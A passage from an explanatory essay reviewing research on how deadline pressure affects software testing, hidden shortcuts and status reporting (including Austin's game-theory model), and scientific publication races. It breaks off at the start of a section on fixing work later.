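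A low p-value also does not rule out the other problems. With enough projects, the imaginary company above would produce an extremely low p-value even though pressure had no effect there. Discarding the weak results would also be a mistake. If pressure raised defects by 20 per cent, but each study was so small that it had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting this, about seven studies in ten would find nothing significant. Combining the estimated effect sizes, with more weight given to the more precise ones, would be better, but the studies measured outcomes as different as client satisfaction and eye movements, which cannot sensibly be averaged.

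### What holds up, and what a better study would need

The evidence still supports the claim that pressure lowers quality, mainly because some of it comes from experiments. Researchers give people the same task and decide how long they get, so the task can't be harder for the rushed group. The company studies also find that pressure lowers quality, but their percentages could be too high or too low. Nan and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their claim that managers can tighten schedules without harming quality, because a team scores better on their measure when it finds fewer defects.

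Most of the studies are consistent with an increase of zero to about 50 per cent, but escaped defects could rise by much more if pressure also weakens testing, as they did in the table.

A convincing study would assign deadlines at random. A company could do this with hundreds of small, similar pieces of work, or pay several teams to build the same program on different schedules. Where that is too expensive, researchers could look for deadlines that the company doesn't control. Tax software, for example, has to be ready when the filing season opens. If the legislature settles the new rules in October one year and in December the next, the programmers lose two months for reasons that have little to do with their skill. The researchers would still have to check that the late rules weren't also more complicated.

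They would then need to test all the projects equally. The same independent testers could spend the same number of hours on every finished version, without knowing which teams had been in a hurry, and grade each defect by severity. They should also examine the cancelled projects where there is software to run.

Such a study would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase in defects, if the number of defects in comparable projects typically varies by half the average (a standard deviation of 50 per cent). Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in total.

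## What happens to testing and review when time runs short?

Weak testing can do users more harm than careless programming. In the invented example of two companies, the rushed program had 120 defects, and 60 of them reached users. If its testers had still found 80 per cent, only 24 would have remained. So it matters whether tight schedules weaken testing, and by how much.

### Why testing loses time first

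Managers who are running late often try to catch up by shortening testing, because it comes last, according to *Software Quality at Top Speed* (1996), in the magazine *Software Development*. They may not learn they are late until testing is about to begin.

Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, explains that a half-written program is hard to measure, so in the early stages people tend to report how much of their time they have used. A programmer who has spent 45 of the 100 days allowed for a task reports that it is 45 per cent done. These reports match the plan until the days have nearly run out, when little may be left on the schedule except testing.

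Abdel-Hamid's example is a NASA project to write software for controlling a satellite. The managers expected 16,000 lines of code, 1,100 person-days and 320 working days. The project took 24,400 lines, 2,200 person-days and 380 working days. For most of the design and coding, the managers kept to the original completion date, even as they realised that the program was growing. They could not delay much, because NASA wanted the software frozen 90 days before the launch. Abdel-Hamid describes a burst of late hiring rather than a cut in testing, so a fixed deadline doesn't have to reduce testing time, though the extra staff cost money.

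Reviews, in which colleagues read a document or a piece of code to look for defects, tend to pile up before internal deadlines, even though a team can hold them throughout a project. Chatzigeorgiou and Antoniadis (2003) observed that this happens because managers give too little attention to scheduling them. Kuutila and colleagues cite a survey of 226 people in which 75 per cent named time pressure as an obstacle to reviews, more than named any other obstacle. This is good evidence that people find it hard to make time for reviews, but it doesn't show how many they skipped or what those reviews would have found.

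Some teams also use pair programming, in which two people write code together and check each other's work as they go. A study of 31 developers at four companies, also in the review, found that time pressure, such as near a release, led them to work alone to get more done.

### How skipped checks add to the pressure

Skipping a check saves time at first but can lose more later. In an invented example, a team that is behind schedule drops a round of reviews. The reviews would have taken ten working days and found 40 defects, each fixable in a quarter of a day, so the team saves 20 days. Testers later find 30 of the defects, and each now takes a full day to fix because other code has come to depend on the faulty part. Those fixes take 30 days, ten more than the team saved, and ten defects are still in the program. If the team makes up the lost time by cutting tests, more of those ten will reach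 users.

Abdel-Hamid and his colleague Stuart Madnick built a loop of this kind into a simulation of software projects, based on interviews with managers in five organisations. A simulated project comes under pressure when the remaining work needs more days than the team has left. People then work longer hours, but they also make more errors and catch fewer of them. The errors they catch add to the remaining work, which raises the pressure again, and the rest stay in the product.

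Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992), in *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, give the equations for a related model. Its rate of new errors is

new errors = *P* × *N* × *Y* × *M* + *P* × *U* × *Z*

Here *P* is the amount of work the team produces and *N* is the normal number of errors per unit of work. *Y* is a multiplier that rises with schedule pressure, and *M* is another that rises when the team takes on inexperienced people. The second half of the equation covers errors caused by earlier ones. *U* stands for the undetected defects left over from previous stages, such as wrongly written requirements, and *Z* stands for how many new errors they cause.

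Lin and colleagues use a multiplication factor of about 15 between requirements and code for software that runs on the ground, and about 25 for flight software. The number of errors found depends on how much work the team inspects, how many errors that work contains, and how well the inspectors spot them. Other things being equal, a team that halves its inspections finds half as many errors, and *U* grows.

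A little pressure does not necessarily start the spiral. Lin and colleagues assume that people normally spend about 60 per cent of their working time on the project and the rest on phone calls, coffee breaks and other business. Under pressure the share can rise towards 100 per cent, which would give the project up to two-thirds more time without any overtime. Problems start when that reserve is used up. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, by van Oorschot, Sengupta and van Wassenhove, presents a later version of Abdel-Hamid's model. In this version, a team that works overtime for too long becomes exhausted and refuses to do any more until it has recovered, which takes about 40 working days.

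*Dynamics of concurrent software development* (Rahmandad and Weiss, 2009) models how time pressure on one release affects the next. In the model, hurried developers skip checks and have no time to improve their tools. The next release uses much of the same code and many of the same people, so it inherits the defects and loses staff to repairs. Rahmandad describes the results as "tipping dynamics", meaning that past some point the problems sustain themselves. In a related paper, *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, he suggests how even a well-run firm could pass that point. Its managers raise the workload to what their staff seem able to handle, before they can see all the extra work this will create.

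These models show how a small delay could grow into a large one, but not how often it does, because the loop is an assumption. The *Appendix* to van Oorschot's paper offers some outside support, reporting five case studies of Abdel-Hamid's model in organisations that had not supplied the original interviews. One was the NASA project, whose schedule, cost and staffing the model reproduced closely. But a model with more than 100 causal links can fit a project's history for the wrong reasons, and a good fit to staffing levels is weak evidence about skipped tests.

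### What hurried testers miss

Experiments provide better evidence about testing. Researchers distinguish between a tester's effectiveness, the total number of defects found, and efficiency, the number found per hour. Time pressure often lowers effectiveness but raises efficiency.

In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) had 130 students at a Finnish university look for defects in a text editor. The researchers had added 24 defects to the ones the editor already had. One year's class of 79 students had two hours. The next year's class of 51 had no time limit and took almost ten hours on average. Both classes knew that more than half of their grade for the exercise depended on how many defects they found.

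Hurried students found an average of 7.58 defects each, compared with 11.28 for unhurried students. But the hurried students found more defects per hour, 3.79 compared with 1.14, and a smaller share of their reports were false or incomprehensible, 18 per cent compared with 27 per cent.

Mäntylä and Itkonen then compared one thorough tester with several quick ones. They combined the students' individual results by computer in 10,000 random orders and counted the different defects each simulated group would have found. Five hurried testers, using ten hours between them, found 19.32 defects, 71 per cent more than one unhurried tester found in about the same time. Two hurried testers found slightly more than one unhurried tester, in four combined hours instead of ten.

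It would be easy to conclude that hurry is good for testing, but the 71 per cent compares five people with one. Different people notice different things, and that advantage doesn't depend on rushing them. If we compare groups of the same size, the hurried testers always find fewer:

| Testers in the group | Defects found, two hours each | Defects found, no time limit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
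| 1 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 19.3 | 25.4 | 24% |
| 10 | 25.8 | 32.5 | 21% |
| 40 | 40.9 | 44.4 | 8% |

A company that can't move its release date could add testers, if it can find them, because a large enough crowd makes up for most of what each hurried person misses. It would also have to sort through duplicates, since about half of the valid reports from five hurried testers would repeat something another of the five had found.

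The difference in efficiency is harder to interpret. Testers probably find the obvious defects first, so their hourly rate is likely to fall over time. The unhurried students might have found just as many defects in their first two hours as the hurried ones did. To learn whether pressure made people faster, one would have to compare the two classes at the two-hour mark, rather than an average over two hours with an average over ten.

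An older study of document reviews, by Biffl and Halling, compared groups with single reviewers over the same total hours. People read for as long as they liked, and the study recorded what each had found after two hours, four hours and so on. Two people who read for two hours each together found 16 per cent of the defects, while one person reading for four hours found 18 per cent. With six hours in total, three people found 22.5 per cent and one found 21 per cent, so splitting the time made hardly any difference. Mäntylä and Itkonen believe the result would have been different under time pressure. They may be right, but their own experiment can't confirm it. Its two classes came from different years, and the unhurried students worked unsupervised and reported their own hours.

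*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports a better-controlled experiment. In it, 54 students read the requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, looked for defects in them, and outlined tests for the finished program. Most did this twice, once under time pressure and once without it. There was no fixed time limit, but the researchers multiplied the marks of students under pressure by a number that fell the longer they took, from 1.8 after five minutes to 0.2 after 85.

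Participants under time pressure found 4.32 defects on average, compared with 4.77 without it, a drop of about 9 per cent that was not statistically significant. Defects found per hour increased from about 4.3 to 5.90 under pressure, a statistically significant rise. Participants' test outlines scored almost the same in both conditions, but they wrote them considerably faster under pressure.

This doesn't show that time pressure is harmless. The estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a small gain to a medium-sized loss. The pressure was also mild. The exercise was worth at most 3.6 per cent of the course points, and students could carry on if they thought there was more to find, which a tester whose time has run out can't do. And because the researchers didn't grade the defects by severity, the students under pressure could have missed more of the serious ones without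 this appearing in the count.

Students who took longer tended to find more defects, but those who felt more rushed didn't find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that pressure reduced the number of defects found only because people spent less time looking. If so, a calm tester will do no better than an anxious one in the same amount of time, and a project needs more hours or more people to find more defects.

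Faster code reviews also seem to find fewer defects. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite a study by Kemerer and Paulk in which people who read fewer than 200 lines an hour found 56 to 66 per cent of the defects, while those who read more than 800 found 29 to 33 per cent. Careful reviewers may read more slowly, so slowing everyone down might not increase the share of defects found by that much.

A modest drop in the number of defects that testers find can greatly increase the number that escape. Suppose that unhurried testers find 80 of a program's 100 defects, so 20 escape. If hurrying makes them miss about a third of those 80, as it did for single testers in the first experiment, they find about 54 and 46 escape. With the 24 per cent shortfall for groups of five, 39 escape. Even the 9 per cent drop in the second experiment, if it was real, would mean about 27 escaped defects, an increase of more than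 a third. All three figures assume that the programmers make no extra mistakes.

### Do short release cycles make this worse?

A company can avoid one big rush at the end of a project by releasing small updates often. Its testers then face a deadline every few weeks instead of every year or so, but each deadline covers less new work.

According to Mäntylä and colleagues, Firefox's makers narrowed their regression testing, which checks that new changes haven't broken old features, when they moved to rapid releases. They also hired contractors and relied less on a large community of volunteer testers. The narrower testing may have been sensible, since a small update has fewer ways to break things. Relying less on volunteers is more worrying, because a large crowd made up for short testing times in the student experiment. The number of bugs didn't rise after the switch, but the number that people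 called "showstoppers" did.

Van Oorschot and colleagues used their simulation to look for the best length of cycle. They took a project planned to last 260 working days, divided it into equal parts, and counted the errors that nobody had detected by the end:

| Cycles | Length of each (working days) | Undetected errors if requirements stay the same | Undetected errors if customers change them |
|---|---|---|---|
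| 1 | 260 | 239 | 239 |
| 5 | 52 | 160 | 191 |
| 13 | 20 | 416 | 839 |

With a single deadline, the team doesn't notice that it is short of time until day 137, more than halfway through the schedule. It then works overtime until it becomes exhausted on day 211. With five deadlines, the team starts earlier and spreads out its effort. With 13, the first few arrive before the team has learned to work quickly, unfinished work spills into the next cycle, and people have no time to recover. The journal version, *Under Pressure*, concludes that cycles of two to three months work best.

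I wouldn't rely on that figure, and the table's last row in particular depends on some debatable assumptions.

In the model, the team loses half of its newly gained experience at the end of every cycle. The formula for change requests adds 78 tasks for 13 cycles and none for one cycle, although customers who wait a year for a program may well want changes too. Each cycle must also deliver its full share of the work, whereas a real team can often leave an unfinished feature for the next release. The more believable result is that frequent deadlines help when people can postpone work and hurt otherwise.

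### What protects testing from a tight schedule

Experienced people may cope better with pressure, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues, students who had worked in the software industry found slightly more defects under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while the others found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and it was the clearest of several comparisons. Research on golfers and chess players also suggests that experience helps. Hurrying made novice golfers less accurate and expert golfers more accurate, and it harmed masters' chess moves less than weaker players' moves. However, Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment on short software maintenance tasks in which less knowledgeable programmers improved by 16 per cent under pressure and more knowledgeable ones by only 6 per cent.

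Managers can help by controlling the pace, for instance by coordinating tasks and changing priorities when necessary, as in the teams that Maruping and colleagues studied. But moving interim dates doesn't help if the final deadline stays the same. In a product development project that the review describes, managers let the internal schedule slip in this way, and the pressure increased.

Another possible safeguard is to make people explain their decisions. Fehrenbacher and Smith asked people to choose software to buy, and found that they searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to justify their choice in writing. A tester who had to write down which checks were left out, and why, would also find it harder to drop them quietly, though choosing software is a different task from testing it. Pair programming might help in a similar way, since developers in another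 study thought that pairs were more disciplined, but the study of 31 developers found that it is one of the things people give up when a release is near.

The most direct remedy is slack, or spare time built into the schedule. Van Oorschot and colleagues note that teams with spare time often waste it by starting slowly or polishing features that nobody asked for, and so have none left when something goes wrong. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that avoided this by setting aside separate buffer periods. After several weeks of ordinary development, everyone paused writing new code, and managers assigned no tasks in advance. Teams used the time to review their work and deal with problems and changed requirements. They kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. This result concerns punctuality rather than defects, but a team that reaches the testing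 stage on time does not have to shorten testing to make up for a delay.

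## Why do people hide shortcuts, and can more pressure reduce them?

Spare time in a schedule is less useful if people hide that they are running late. A developer who can't finish on time can ask for more time or take a shortcut, which means deliberately cutting quality to meet the deadline, usually without telling anyone.

*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from INFORMS, a society for operations research, describes developers who were running late installing software in a new factory. They met their deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their own part in it would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

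### The stigma of admitting a delay

Those developers kept quiet because the blame for a delay tends to fall on whoever reports it. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes weekly meetings at a large defence contractor where every team leader concealed that their part of the project was behind schedule. Each hoped that someone else would have to admit a delay first, which would push back the whole schedule and give the others extra time without any of the blame. The paper also quotes a manager at a car maker, who said that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

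Ford and Sterman simulated how this affects a project, based on a company's plan to develop a computer chip in 39 weeks. When the simulated staff hid every known problem until final testing, the project finished 15 weeks later than when they hid none. Errors left in the finished product rose from under 1 per cent of the project's work to 6.8 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is believable because problems take more work to fix later.

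Biased reporting seems to be common in software. The blog post *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting* quotes research in which project managers wrote biased reports 60 per cent of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

People also take shortcuts for reasons other than fear of blame. In a laboratory experiment and a five-day diary study, Phan, Nishioka and colleagues (2023) found that people took shortcuts when their progress felt slow, partly out of frustration (*Goal Progress Velocity as a Determinant of Shortcut Behaviors*). In *Workload, Risks, and Goal Framing as Antecedents of Shortcut Behaviors* (Beck, Scholer and Schmidt), people directed simulated air traffic. Those told that efficiency was an obligation tended to see shortcuts as a useful way to handle a heavy workload, even when the shortcuts were very risky.

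### How more impossible deadlines could mean fewer shortcuts

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School proposed that managers set impossible deadlines more often, so that lateness would become normal and people would have less reason to hide it. His argument uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) set out the model in full and was the first study to test it.

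Suppose Anna and Ben are developers with the same manager. Each gets a task with a deadline that has probability *p* of being impossible to meet with good work. If Anna's deadline is realistic, she does good work on time. If it is impossible, she can either report a delay and do the work properly, or take a shortcut and appear to be on time. She doesn't know whether Ben's deadline is impossible too, and the manager can't detect shortcuts.

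The model has three costs:

- *C* is the career cost of being late when your colleague appears to be on time.
- *Q*₁ is the cost to each developer if one of them takes a shortcut, because poor software damages the reputation of everyone at the company.
- *Q*₂ is the cost to each developer if both take shortcuts.

The model assumes that *C* is the largest of these and *Q*₁ the smallest. Anna's average cost per task then depends on what she and Ben do when they face impossible deadlines:

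| | Ben reports delays | Ben takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna reports delays** | p(1 − p)C | p(C + Q₁) |
| **Anna takes shortcuts** | pQ₁ | p²Q₂ + 2p(1 − p)Q₁ |

If both report delays, Anna pays *C* only when her deadline is impossible and Ben's isn't, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). If she switches to shortcuts while Ben stays honest, she pays *Q*₁ whenever her own deadline is impossible. Honest reporting by both is stable, meaning that neither gains by switching alone, if

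*p*(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *pQ*₁

Dividing both sides by *p* gives (1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q*₁, and so

*p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁/*C*

With *Q*₁ = 2 and *C* = 4, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose Anna has an impossible deadline and expects Ben to be honest. If *p* is 0.4, Ben has a 60 per cent chance of being on time, so Anna loses 2.4 on average by reporting a delay. She loses only 2 by taking a shortcut, so she takes it. If *p* is 0.6, she loses only 1.6 on average by reporting the delay, so she reports it.

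If the manager punishes lateness twice as hard, so that *C* = 8, the threshold rises to 0.75. When being the only one late hurts more, lateness has to be more common before people will admit to it.

This is why Austin concludes that adding slack doesn't always preserve quality. In the first case, where the threshold is 0.5, suppose 60 per cent of deadlines are impossible and everyone reports delays honestly. If a manager adds enough slack to reduce the share of impossible deadlines to 40 per cent, which is below the threshold, the model predicts shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks. With much more slack, so that only 10 per cent of deadlines are impossible, it predicts shortcuts in 10 of every 100.

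Crossing the threshold in the other direction doesn't guarantee honesty, however, because both developers taking shortcuts is still a stable outcome too. If Ben always takes shortcuts, he never looks late, so Anna is certain to incur *C* if she reports a delay. With *Q*₂ = 3 and *p* = 0.6, her loss would be 5.2 if she reported the delay and 2.6 if she took a shortcut. Both would be better off if both were honest, but neither wants to be the only one who is.

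Austin expected developers to settle on honesty above the threshold because it leaves both better off, but that requires a good deal of trust. At *p* = 0.6, Anna saves 0.4 by reporting if Ben is honest and loses 2.6 if he isn't, so she should report only if she is at least 87 per cent sure that he will be honest. At *p* = 0.9, she needs to be only 64 per cent sure. The defence contractor's meetings look a lot like a group stuck in the bad outcome, since everyone was late and nobody admitted it.

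### What students did in the experiments

Basten and colleagues ran two experiments with students finishing a software development course at a German university. The researchers set *Q*₁ = 2, *Q*₂ = 3 and *C* = 4, and varied *p*. In the first experiment, 48 students read about the situation and chose high or low quality whenever they drew an impossible deadline, but did no programming. They played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another, and each penalty reduced their pay. In the second, 124 students did simple web-page coding tasks over 11 rounds.

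The last column of this table comes from dividing the number of shortcuts by the number of tasks:

| Experiment | Probability of an impossible deadline | Honest reports, as a share of impossible deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.4 | 24.6% | 30% |
| | 0.6 | 58.0% | 25% |
| | 0.75 | 56.3% | 33% |
| | 0.9 | 78.7% | 19% |
| Coding tasks | 0.4 | 42.5% | 26% |
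| | 0.5 | 55.4% | 24% |
| | 0.7 | 62.9% | 27% |
| | 0.9 | 60.3% | 36% |

Honesty was more common at *p* = 0.9 than at 0.4 in both experiments, as Austin would expect. The model also predicts a sharp switch at 0.5, with no honest reports below that threshold and only honest reports at or above it, but the students gave a mix of honest and dishonest reports at every level.

Users care about how many shortcuts end up in the software, and in the coding experiment students under more pressure took more of them. Students at *p* = 0.9 were more likely to be honest about an impossible deadline than students at 0.4, but they faced twice as many, so they took shortcuts in 36 per cent of tasks, compared with 26 per cent at 0.4. Basten and colleagues write that shortcuts became rarer above the threshold in this experiment too, but they define the rate of shortcuts as a share of all deadline situations,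 and their own counts show that this rate rose. Their suggestion that time pressure "can be software engineering's best friend" therefore rests on the first experiment, which did not involve writing software.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The main results were highly significant, but the tests treated every decision as independent. The 1,524 decisions in the first experiment came from only 48 people, who were also reacting to their partners. When the researchers compared pairs of students instead, the trend towards honesty was significant with the second partner (p = 0.023) but not with the first (p = 0.105). The trend was not significant in the coding experiment (p = 0.173).

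The best evidence for the model is that both partners chose high quality more often after students changed partners. In the first experiment, when nearly every deadline was impossible (*p* = 0.9), both did so about 60 per cent of the time in the first 24 rounds and almost always in the next 24. So people can learn to coordinate on honesty under such deadlines.

The players were helped by learning after each round whether their partner had delivered high or low quality, which real developers may not find out. Several students in the first experiment said they had behaved differently in the last round because their partner could no longer take revenge. Some of the honesty may therefore have depended on fear of retaliation, which works only when colleagues can see each other's shortcuts. In an earlier trial with different costs and a threshold of two-thirds, players failed to coordinate on honesty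 even at *p* = 0.9. The researchers then chose costs that gave a lower threshold.

### What the model leaves out

In Austin's model, bad software comes only from deliberate shortcuts. Real developers also make honest mistakes, and the company studies suggest that tight schedules probably increase defects overall. A team could report every delay and still ship worse software because everyone was rushing.

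Nobody in the model gets tired either, so Anna faces her ninth impossible deadline in a row exactly as she faced her first. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) reports an experiment suggesting that a run of demanding goals wears down people's self-control and so leads to more unethical behaviour. If that's right, constant pressure could cause the dishonesty it is supposed to remove. But Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment of this kind with 101 participants and didn't find the expected effects, so this objection is plausible but not established.

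An older experiment suggests that missing a target most of the time doesn't in itself make people honest about it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students one minute at a time to make words from seven letters, then had them report their results anonymously. Some students had a goal of nine words, which they met in 13 to 24 per cent of rounds. About 23 per cent of those with an unpaid goal falsely claimed to have met it at least once, as did 30 per cent of those who earned $2 each time they met it. Among students with no goal, 10.5 per cent overstated their results in this way. The researchers had told the unpaid group that many students managed nine words, so falling short may still have been embarrassing, whereas Austin's argument depends on people knowing that everyone else is failing too.

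Managers can also sometimes detect shortcuts. Suppose the manager has a one in four chance of catching Anna's shortcut, and being caught lowers her payoff by 4. A shortcut then lowers her payoff by an extra 1 on average, and the threshold in the first case falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, suggests regular code reviews to catch shortcuts, but notes that two developers who both take them may not report each other.

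Reviews are also among the hardest things for busy teams to fit in, and closer scrutiny can backfire. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found that some project teams thought their auditors were unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors mistook the defensiveness for deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the distrust worse.

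Under the same formula, managers can also discourage shortcuts by punishing lateness less, which is less painful than setting more impossible deadlines. If *C* falls from 4 to 2, the same as *Q*₁, honest reporting is stable however rare impossible deadlines are. If half of deadlines are impossible and *C* falls below 1.5, shortcuts by both developers stop being stable, and Anna no longer has to trust Ben. Jones points out that developers might then ask for more time whenever they felt like it. He also doubts that the model has any practical use, because nobody can estimate its costs reasonably well. That's a good reason not to aim for a particular value of *p*, but a manager doesn't need exact numbers to stop punishing people who admit that they are late.

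Austin advised managers to separate plans from deadlines by adding time to their estimates when planning and subtracting time when setting deadlines for developers. That at least keeps the impossible deadlines out of the company's plans. But Basten and colleagues doubt that managers could stop developers from discussing the policy with one another.

### Does the same logic apply to a release race?

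None of these studies involved AI companies, so applying the model to them is an inference. Suppose two companies plan to launch similar AI models at about the same time, and each has a probability *p* of being unable to finish its safety evaluations by then. A company that can't finish can either delay openly or quietly cut some tests and launch on time.

*C* is now the business a company loses by being late when its rival isn't. It comes from the market, so no manager can decide to lower it, though it still disappears if both companies are late. *Q*₁ is the cost a company itself expects to bear if it launches with tests missing.

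In Austin's model, both developers suffer when either takes a shortcut. An AI company's failure may also hurt its rival, for example by bringing in stricter laws, but it may send customers to that rival. Much of the harm could fall on people outside both companies. Suppose a company loses 4 if it alone is late, and cutting tests causes expected harm of 2. If the company bears all of that harm, open delay is stable once *p* reaches 0.5. If it bears only a quarter, the threshold is 0.875. More rivals could also raise the threshold. With five companies that each bear the full harm, it is about 0.84 if a late company loses 4 whenever any of the other four is on time.

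Managers often can't trace a software failure to the developer who caused it, but everyone knows which company released a particular AI model. This difference favours honesty, and it should make *Q*₁ larger, at least when the failure is public.

Some companies have recently been open about delays. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic announced its own delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described it as a delay of at least six weeks to training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in general releases. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause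 on the release of its next AI model*).

This fits the idea that a delay hurts a company less once a rival has admitted to one. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else, and share prices don't measure how many customers a company loses by being late. We also can't learn from public delays how often companies have quietly cut tests to launch on time.

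## What do scientific races and drug-review deadlines add?

Software projects rarely have a rival about to launch the same product, and their testers rarely have to decide whether something is safe enough for the public. Economists have studied the first situation among biologists racing to publish the same discovery, and political scientists have studied the second among officials who review new medicines against a deadline.

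### Biologists racing to publish the same protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a complicated shape. Structural biologists work out these shapes, which helps other scientists understand diseases and design drugs. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and adjust a computer model until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. A team can get a more accurate result by growing better crystals or refining the model for longer, but the extra time increases the risk that another team will publish first.

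Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, set out this choice as a mathematical model. Leaving aside the cost of waiting for a reward, a team expects to gain

*P* × *Q* × [*πF* + (1 − *π*)*S*]

Here *P* is the project's potential, meaning the acclaim a perfect result would bring, and *Q* is the share of that potential the team achieves, which rises with the time spent on the project. *F* is the share of credit for finishing first, *S* is the smaller share for finishing second, and *π* is the team's chance of finishing first.

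In an invented example, a team can achieve 70 per cent of a project's potential in six months or 90 per cent in a year. The first team to finish gets full credit and the second gets half. The team should take the year if it has no rival. If it has one, its chance of finishing first is 80 per cent if it takes six months and 30 per cent if it takes a year. Its expected share of the credit is then 90 per cent if it rushes and 65 per cent if it takes the year, so rushing is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the project's potential and careful work is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The team should rush if it thinks the chance that it has a rival is more than about 82 per cent.

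The model predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important questions, because promising projects attract more teams, which makes a rival more likely. A project's potential gives no direct reason to hurry, since it multiplies the reward for rushed and careful work alike.

Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, each the first of its kind. They needed three measures:

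- **Competition.** They counted a race when a second team had already submitted a near-identical protein by the time the first team's structure became public. The archive normally releases every submission within a year, so losing teams appear in the data even if they give up on publishing.
- **Potential.** They predicted how often other papers would cite each structure in its first three years, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained about 18 per cent of the variation in citations.
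- **Quality.** They combined the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the model fits data held back as a check, and how many amino acids sit at implausible angles.

The archive calculates or checks the quality scores itself, using the same method for every structure. The scores therefore avoid the main problem with software defect counts, which fall when people search less thoroughly for defects.

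Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race (roughly 10 per cent of the time instead of 6). Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

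### Was it the race or the difficulty?

Important proteins might simply be harder to work out, just as difficult software projects tend to be both late and faulty. Hill and Stein checked this in several ways. The figures below come from multiplying their estimates by the gap between high-potential and low-potential projects:

| Comparison of high-potential with low-potential projects | Time saved | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
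|---|---|---|
| Competing labs, no adjustment | 2.4 months | 0.7 |
| Adjusted for the protein's size | 2.3 months | 0.6 |
| Same lead scientist | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.5 |
| Relative to publicly funded groups with less reason to race | 4.3 months | 0.4 |

The last comparison is the most informative. Governments fund structural-genomics groups to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other labs, so they have less to lose if someone beats them. If important proteins were simply harder to map, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen as steeply with rising potential as it did for other labs, but it did not.

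Quality fell as potential rose in the publicly funded groups too, but less steeply. These groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, whereas the competing labs spent less time on them. At low potential, both kinds of lab produced work of similar quality. This is good evidence that competition caused part of the loss, though it assumes that potential and hidden difficulty are equally correlated in both kinds of lab. The 0.4 could also be too low, since the publicly funded groups may care somewhat about being first.

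The publicly funded groups were faster overall, by more than a year on average, largely because they often didn't write a paper. (The archive's dates cover only the period from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure.) The quality of their work was no worse. So a short project isn't necessarily rushed, and the number of days alone is a poor guide to quality when people do different amounts of work.

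One result fits the theory badly. Structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein explain that scientists react to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals appear, so recorded races are a noisy measure of pressure.

They tried to get around this by using the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. In this estimate, a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race was associated with about two months less work and a quality loss of 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is valid only if human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason. Taken literally, it implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hardly believable,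 so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

### What scientists say they would skip

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Each read a randomly assigned version of an imaginary project. Those expecting to publish it in a top journal put the probability of a rival at 72 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent for those expecting a middling one. Both figures are far above the recorded rate of races, which supports the idea that the archive captures only a small part of the competition scientists feel.

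In a second scenario, biologists who were told that a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, while those told that one was very likely said 11 months. Yet the second group scored only 3.4 per cent lower on planned checks, such as repeating experiments and reviewing code, and between 5 and 10 per cent lower on repeating the main experiment or running additional ones.

So the biologists expected to save about a third of their time while dropping few of their checks. They might have planned to work longer hours or set aside other projects. They might also have planned to do the same checks less thoroughly, or been reluctant to admit that they would skip some. If their answers are accurate, competition can shorten a schedule by much more than it reduces testing.

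The effect extends beyond structural biology. Hill and Stein sent the survey to nearly 100,000 researchers in other sciences and received 8,237 complete responses. Scientists facing a likely rival planned to finish sooner in every field. They also planned fewer checks in ten of the 11 estimates, nine of them statistically significant. But most recipients didn't complete the survey, and those who did may not be typical.

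### Fixing the work later

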